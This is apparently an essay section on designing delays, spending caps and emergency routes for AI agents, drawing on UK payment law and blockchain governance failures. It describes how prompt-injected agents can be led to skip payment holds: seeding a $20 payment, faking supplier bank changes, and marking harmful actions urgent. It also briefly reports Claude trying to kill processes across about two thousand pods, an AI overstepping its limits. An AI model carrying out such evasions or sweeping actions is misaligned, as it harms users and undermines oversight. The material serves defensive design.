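The bank may use the delay only to contact the customer or others who can help it decide whether to make the payment, and to try to talk the customer out of paying. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates UK payment firms, explains the limits in its *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024). A bank has to release a payment as soon as it has established that it should, and can't make a policy of always waiting until the fourth day.

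Those conversations can matter more than the wait. In interviews for Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), payment firms described specialist teams that call customers to interrupt a scam, which they called "breaking the spell". Victims left alone may take far longer than four days to realise what has happened. In 594 investment fraud cases handled by Refundee, which represents victims, the average time to report the scam was as long as 18 months. If people noticed such scams at a constant rate with that average, a four-day hold would catch fewer than 1% of them, so the bank's own checks have to raise the suspicion.

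Stopping a payment in time also matters because the money is hard to get back. After the UK made it mandatory to reimburse fraud victims in October 2024, the firms that had sent the payments recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims.

The law makes the bank pay any charges and interest that the customer incurs because of the delay, such as a late fee on a credit card, whether or not the payment eventually goes through. Banks also reimburse many victims of fraud, so they bear part of the cost both when they delay a payment too long and when they let a fraudulent one through. This gives them a reason to choose carefully which payments to hold, but they can ignore the customer's wider losses from a delay, such as a missed investment, because they don't have to cover them.

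The FCA warns banks that unusual payments aren't necessarily suspicious, because even people with steady habits sometimes make them. Its draft guidance listed risk factors, but some firms objected that the list would encourage them to delay any payment that matched it. The FCA replaced the list with general principles.

A hold can also harm honest customers when the recipient doesn't know about it. Some firms told the FCA that a merchant might think a delayed payment had been cancelled and not send the goods, and then receive the money days later. An agent could make this worse by buying the same item elsewhere, so its user pays twice. The FCA encourages the payer's and recipient's banks to share information about delayed payments but doesn't require it.

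### Evidence on fraud and on honest customers

There appears to be no published evaluation of the UK's delay power. Frontier Economics evaluated two related policies, the reimbursement requirement and the publication of data on how firms handle fraud, but it lists the law on delayed payments as outside its scope.

Frontier found that the monthly value of scam payments sent through Faster Payments, the UK's main instant payment system, was about 21% lower after October 2024 than in 2023, a drop of about £73 million a year. The reimbursement requirement began on 7 October 2024 and the delay power on 30 October, so the timing can't separate their effects. Frontier attributes at least part of the fall to reimbursement, because the firms that improved the most were those with the highest fraud rates before the policy.

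One firm told Frontier that it had started holding higher-risk payments before releasing them, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast. But it had also introduced machine-learning models, closer monitoring of incoming payments and clearer warnings, so it is unclear how much the holds contributed.

Some fraud seems to have moved to payments that the reimbursement requirement doesn't cover. Losses to international scams rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, after several stable years. Losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but they were already growing before the requirement began.

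Frontier found that stronger fraud controls had added some inconvenience, mostly for higher-risk payments, and found limited evidence of wider harm to consumers or businesses. Use of Faster Payments continued to grow. These findings are reassuring, but they don't show how many honest payments banks held, or for how long. In 2024 the FCA told banks to record the length, grounds and outcome of each delay, and it planned to collect such data. If it published the results, they would provide the missing figures.

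The government's forecast doesn't settle the question either. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an official body that reviews the government's estimates, examined the forecast in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024). The Treasury expected between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments to raise a potential fraud alert and put the policy's net benefit at £87.7 million. Payment firms would save £86.3 million on reimbursing victims, and victims would avoid £1.4 million in fees. These two amounts make up the entire net benefit, so the forecast deducts nothing for the time that honest customers lose. The committee rated the plan for monitoring the policy as weak.

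### Why most payments don't wait

Suppose a bank processes a million payments, of which 100 are frauds worth £2,000 each, and a hold costs £1 per payment. Holding every payment costs £1 million and can save at most £200,000. If the bank holds only the riskiest 2,400 payments (0.24%), and these include 60 of the frauds, the holds cost £2,400 and can save up to £120,000.

Even in this favourable example, 2,340 of the 2,400 held payments are honest, or 39 for every fraud. The other 40 frauds go through without delay. If fraudsters learn to make half of the 60 held frauds look normal, the most the holds can save falls to £60,000, while their cost hardly changes.

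Other countries base some restrictions on facts a computer can check without judging whether a payment is suspicious. Singapore has a cooling-off period after a customer sets up a new banking token, which is used to confirm their identity. Brazil has lower limits on instant payments made at night or from new devices. Rules like these are well suited to stolen accounts, because a thief often has to set up a new token or device, and the restrictions give the real owner time to notice. They do less against scams in which the victim pays from their usual phone during the day.

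An agent manipulated by a prompt injection is more like a scam victim than a thief. It pays from the usual account with valid credentials, so a check for new devices would find nothing wrong.

### Spending limits for agents

Payment schemes for agents, such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol, let users limit in advance what an agent may spend, for example by amount, merchant and expiry date. If a user lets an agent spend up to $200 at one grocery shop until Sunday, the $200 has to cap the total and not each purchase, or the agent can spend it repeatedly. The restriction to one merchant keeps the agent from paying an attacker directly, but an attacker might still get it to buy gift cards there and send them the codes.

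An expiry date of Sunday stops an agent from paying after that day, but without a cooling-off period, a wrong payment on Friday still goes through immediately.

The UK's delay power would help with only some agent payments. It covers bank transfers in sterling within the UK but not card payments initiated by the merchant. When a separate company sends a transfer order to the bank on a customer's behalf, the FCA expects the bank to treat it like the customer's own order unless the bank has objective reasons not to. So if an agent makes a transfer through such a company, the bank probably would not hold it just because software started it.

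A company can build its own selective hold. For example, its agent might immediately make payments under $1,000 to recipients the company has paid before, and hold all other payments for 24 hours. Regular bills then go out on time, and people have fewer payments to check.

An attacker can avoid the wait by making a payment look familiar. The easiest way is to have the agent send $20 to a new account first. That payment waits 24 hours, but few people would question $20. The account then counts as familiar, and the agent can send it $999 at a time with no delay.

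The system can slow this down by limiting how fast trust in a recipient grows. Suppose an immediate payment can be at most twice the largest payment the recipient has already received, and each payment must go unchallenged for a week before it counts. After the first $20, the attacker can get $40, $80, $160, $320 and $640 in successive weeks, and reaches the $1,000 limit in the sixth week after the first payment. If the system allows one immediate payment per recipient each week, the attacker has taken $1,260 by then, and the company has had six weeks to notice. New suppliers also wait longer for larger payments, but the company can approve those individually.

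An attacker can also redirect payments meant for a familiar recipient, for instance with a fake email saying that a supplier has changed banks. If the system identifies suppliers by name, the next payment goes to the attacker immediately. The system should instead identify them by account number and treat a changed number as a new recipient. The company should then confirm the change with the supplier using contact details it already had, because the email may contain the attacker's phone number.

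Neither measure helps if the attacker controls an account that the company has paid for years, so payments that skip the wait need a separate cap on their running total across all recipients. Once the agent reaches that cap, further payments can wait 24 hours like the others, so a busy week delays legitimate payments but doesn't block them.

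## Which actions should be allowed to skip the wait?

Some actions, such as cancelling a stolen password, can't wait out a cooling-off period, so a system that uses these periods needs exceptions. Someone has to decide which actions qualify.

The agent is a poor choice to decide which actions skip the wait. Suppose a company's holds catch 90% of its agent's wrong actions, and the agent can skip a hold by marking an action as urgent. If it marks 5% of its right actions and 5% of its wrong ones, the holds still catch about 86% of the wrong ones. But an attacker who has manipulated the agent will have it mark every harmful action as urgent, and the holds will catch none of them. An agent that has misunderstood a situation can also mistake it for an emergency.

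The company should instead list in advance the types of action that skip the wait, and the program that manages the holds should apply that list. The program should determine the type from what the action does, whatever the agent calls it. If urgency depends on a deadline, the program should read the deadline from a trusted record, such as the company's invoice system, because an attacker can put any deadline in an email.

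Two organisations run by blockchain code got the exceptions to the wait wrong in opposite ways. In such organisations, token holders vote on software changes, and the code carries out approved changes automatically, usually after a set delay.

### Compound's week-long wait for a repair

Compound is a lending service that pays users rewards in its own token, COMP. In 2019 its developers added a delay of at least two days before any change took effect, so that users could withdraw their money if they objected. Because the delay would also have kept honest administrators from responding quickly to a serious bug, the developers let one account, the pause guardian, stop certain functions immediately. OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the code, lists four such functions, which do not include reward payments: making deposits, borrowing, transferring deposits and seizing borrowers' collateral.

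An update to Compound passed by 729,781 votes to none, according to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021). When it took effect on 29 September 2021, it let some users claim far more COMP than they were due. That evening, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said that nobody had the controls to stop the payments and that any change would take seven days. Users had already claimed about 168,000 COMP, worth around $50 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021).

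Leshner expected the loss to reach 280,000 COMP at most, because the contract that paid the rewards held no more than that. But tokens kept flowing into it from a larger reserve while the error continued. Tally, which makes voting software for such organisations, later put the amount at risk at about 480,000 COMP.

Within hours of the discovery, a member proposed turning off rewards temporarily. The proposal had to go through the same slow process as any other, and its author cancelled it after the vote because it would have made transactions fail at other services that claim rewards automatically. The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update. By mid-October, users had returned about 163,000 COMP, and about 200,000 were still missing.

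### Beanstalk's emergency vote

Beanstalk, which issued a digital currency meant to be worth one dollar, had an emergency route for urgent changes. A proposal could take effect after only one day if it had two-thirds of the votes, and any proposal could use this route, even if it wasn't urgent. gmhacker.eth explains in *Hack Analysis* that the route also let someone vote on a proposal and carry it out in the same transaction, while the ordinary route required voting to end first.

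On 16 April 2022, an attacker submitted two proposals to Beanstalk. One donated $250,000 to Ukraine, and the other transferred Beanstalk's funds to the attacker. The founders saw both, but said at a town hall after the theft that the two proposals had looked like the same donation submitted twice. No proposal had appeared without the development team's knowledge before, which the founders found strange, but they "didn't think much of it".

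Just over a day later, the attacker borrowed more than $1 billion in flash loans, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Depositing the money gave the attacker about 67% of the votes. The attacker used those votes to carry out the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loans. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million. The founders then paused the system, which they could have done the day before.

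### Stop first, repair later

Both cases would have benefited from a rule that lets actions take effect immediately if they reduce exposure, meaning how much the system can still lose, and delays actions that increase it.

| Takes effect immediately | Waits |
|---|---|
| Suspending an account | Deleting or reinstating it |
| Cancelling a password | Giving someone a new one |
| Holding a payment | Sending it |
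| Disconnecting a server | Erasing it or installing new code on it |
| Lowering a limit | Raising it |

At Compound, this rule would have let someone stop the payments on the first evening. Of the roughly 363,000 COMP that users wrongly claimed, about 195,000, worth roughly $56 million at that day's price, went out after that evening. The repair could then have waited a week, and the only harm to honest users would have been late rewards.

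A repair should wait because it can introduce a new error. The security company BlockSec traced Compound's bug to code meant to fix an earlier one. Stopping the payments could also have caused trouble, as the cancelled proposal shows, so Compound would have needed a tested way to stop them, such as paying zero on each claim instead of making the transaction fail.

Beanstalk would have had to wait after the vote before transferring the funds. A second vote count even a minute later would have stopped the attack, because the attacker had to repay the loans within the same transaction. An attacker with a billion dollars of their own could still have won the second count. To stop that attacker, someone would have had to notice the attempted theft and pause the system during the wait, and Beanstalk's founders had already let one suspicious proposal pass.

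The rule should also cover restarts. Compound's guardian could pause a function but not restart it, so a thief who took over that account could not undo a pause. An agent should likewise be able to suspend an account but not reinstate it. The drawback is that a false alarm lasts until someone corrects it, which at Compound would have required the slow process. A company can reduce this harm by letting two people lift a pause the same day.

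An agent that needs to freeze accounts should have a tool that can only freeze accounts, because a broad power isn't safe just because its purpose is protective. In April 2026, the security council of Arbitrum, a blockchain governed by its token holders, froze about 30,766 ETH that a thief had stolen from another project. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council briefly changed a core contract so that it could send a transaction as the thief. It moved the ETH to an address from which only a further governance decision can release it, then restored the contract. This followed the rule that a freeze can be fast but its release must be slow. But commenters on Arbitrum's forum pointed out that the council could use the same power on anyone's money, and they asked for published criteria.

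### A narrower emergency route

Some actions increase exposure but still can't wait, such as paying an overdue bill an hour before the power company cuts off a warehouse. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, as Compound's missing payment control shows, so a company needs an emergency route. Because that route attracts attackers, it should allow less than the ordinary one.

The formula for the best batch size gives a rough idea of how much smaller batches on the emergency route should be. If requests on that route are wrong 25 times as often, because attackers and confused agents prefer it, the best batch is a fifth of the usual size, or about 13 changes instead of the 63 in the earlier example.

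Beanstalk's emergency route had no such limit. A cap of 1% of the funds would have reduced the theft from $77 million to about $770,000, provided the attacker could not repeat the theft. Compound could have used an emergency route that could turn off reward payments for a week and do nothing else.

The emergency route also needs a second approver, and the approvals have to come from separate people with separate credentials. At Beanstalk, one attacker met the two-thirds requirement by supplying nearly all the votes. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* requires nine members of the DAO's twelve-member council to approve an emergency action, which then takes effect without delay. The council's routine changes need the same nine approvals but still have to wait.

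Loosening the requirements for the emergency route increases exposure, so that change should itself have to wait. According to the security company QuillAudits, the trading service Drift moved its security council to a system with two approvals out of five and no delay on 27 March 2026. An attacker had been setting up accounts linked to the council's signers since 23 March. On 1 April, Drift lost $295 million, according to its *Recovery Plan for Affected Users* (2026).

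More approvers also take more time. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 emergency interventions on blockchains. The median time to contain the problem was about 30 minutes when a fixed set of key holders could act, 60 to 90 minutes for a council, and days to weeks when members had to vote. Councils contained more of the damage on average (54% against 38%), but only nine cases involved councils, and those may have been easier. A second approver might therefore add half an hour or more, which is too slow for cancelling a stolen password but acceptable for most payments.

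### Counting and reviewing emergency uses

Someone outside the team that runs the agent should count the uses of the emergency route and review each one afterwards. If an agent uses the route for forty actions in a month but needs it for only three, the company should find out whether the agent is faulty, someone is manipulating it, or the ordinary wait is too long for that work.

Arbitrum's council has to publish a report after each emergency action that explains what it did and why. A review like this could have led Compound to add reward payments to the list of things its guardian can stop. At Beanstalk, a review would have come too late because a single use of the emergency power took everything, so reviews can't replace the cap.

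Some organisations also make emergency powers expire. A proposal on Tally notes that Compound's members must periodically renew their emergency group's power to cancel malicious proposals. At ENS, which manages names on the Ethereum blockchain, a council can cancel proposals but can't make or amend them. ENS's *Security Council* says that anyone may permanently disable this power after two years, a period that ended in July 2026.

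An expiry date makes sense for a power that can do a lot of damage, but it is risky for a simple power to pause. In November 2025, an attacker exploited a flaw in the exchange Balancer. Elem and Talmon report that the team could pause the newer pools of money and contain the loss there, but its power to pause some older pools had expired, and the attack on those pools succeeded. A company should check that it no longer needs the power to pause before letting it expire.

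### When stopping does harm

Protective actions should not all skip the wait, because stopping something can also cause damage. In November 2025, Compound halted some markets as a precaution after an asset fell to $0.86 while its price feed still showed $1.06. Customers in those markets could not withdraw their money until the halt ended, according to The Defiant's *Compound Resumes Withdrawals From USDC USDS Markets After Gauntlet Proposal*. Claude was also trying to stop something when it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods at Anthropic.

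Suppose an agent wrongly thinks that a company's servers are compromised and wants to shut them down. Let p be the chance that it is right, s the hourly cost of having the servers off, and h the hourly damage if they are compromised and stay on. Shutting them down immediately is worthwhile when

p > s/h

The company has 100 servers and can run normally with 90. Turning off one costs $50 an hour, and a compromised one does $5,000 of damage an hour, so the agent should turn it off if there is more than a 1% chance that it is compromised. Turning off all 100 stops the business and costs $400,000 an hour. If all of them were compromised, the damage would be $500,000 an hour, so the agent would have to be more than 80% sure that they were before turning them all off.

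The agent should therefore be able to turn off up to ten servers by itself but need a person's approval for the eleventh. The program should count all the servers that are currently off, so that the agent can't get around the limit with repeated requests. It should also let the agent disconnect a server but not erase it. Then, if the agent is wrong, the company loses some spare capacity until it reconnects the servers.

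Narrowing the scope of a stop doesn't seem to make it much less effective. In Elem and Talmon's sample, stops aimed at particular accounts or functions contained 43.5% of the damage on average, against 40.4% for stops that affected a whole service or network. But a narrow stop can miss some of the addresses an attacker can use. During the Balancer attack, Sonic Labs froze suspected attacker addresses, but an attacker used another address to move the money, and 78.5% of it was lost.

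When a server is under attack, an agent can immediately disconnect it or block the attacker's traffic, since either action reduces exposure. A patch is riskier because it is new code that could break every server it reaches. Waiting days to install it would be dangerous, which is why Dependabot exempts security updates from its cooldown, but the agent can still install it in stages. With 400 servers, it could patch 4, wait five minutes, patch 40 more, and patch the rest after another five minutes.

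An outage at Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for other companies, shows why those ten minutes matter. On 5 December 2025, its engineers were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a serious security flaw. An internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they turned the tool off with a switch meant for quickly disabling faulty rules. This took effect on every server within seconds. Nobody had used the switch on this kind of rule before, and it triggered an old bug. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles, according to Cloudflare (2025).

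Turning off the tool wasn't urgent, even though it looked like a protective action, because the tool had no effect on customers. Automated alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident three minutes after the change. If the change had reached only 1% of servers for the first five minutes, the outage would have affected about 0.3% of traffic, assuming the alerts had come as quickly. Cloudflare's *Code Orange Fail Small Complete* describes a system built since then that releases such settings gradually by default and reverses them automatically if problems appear.

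Cancelling a surgery booking is harder to classify. Suppose an agent reads an email saying that a patient's operation has moved to another hospital and that the old booking must be cancelled today to avoid a $200 fee. Cancelling seems protective, but the patient could lose a place that took months to get. This action therefore belongs on the emergency route, capped at one booking, with the patient as the second approver. The agent should take the deadline from the hospital's booking system and contact the patient on a number already on file.

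If the patient doesn't answer in time, the agent has to either cancel or let the deadline pass. Keeping the booking costs the patient $200 if it really is unnecessary. If a wrong cancellation would do $20,000 of harm, keeping the booking is cheaper on average when more than about 1% of such requests are wrong. The share is probably higher among requests that arrive by email with a same-day deadline. Keeping an unnecessary booking may also leave the hospital with an empty operating slot that another patient could have used.
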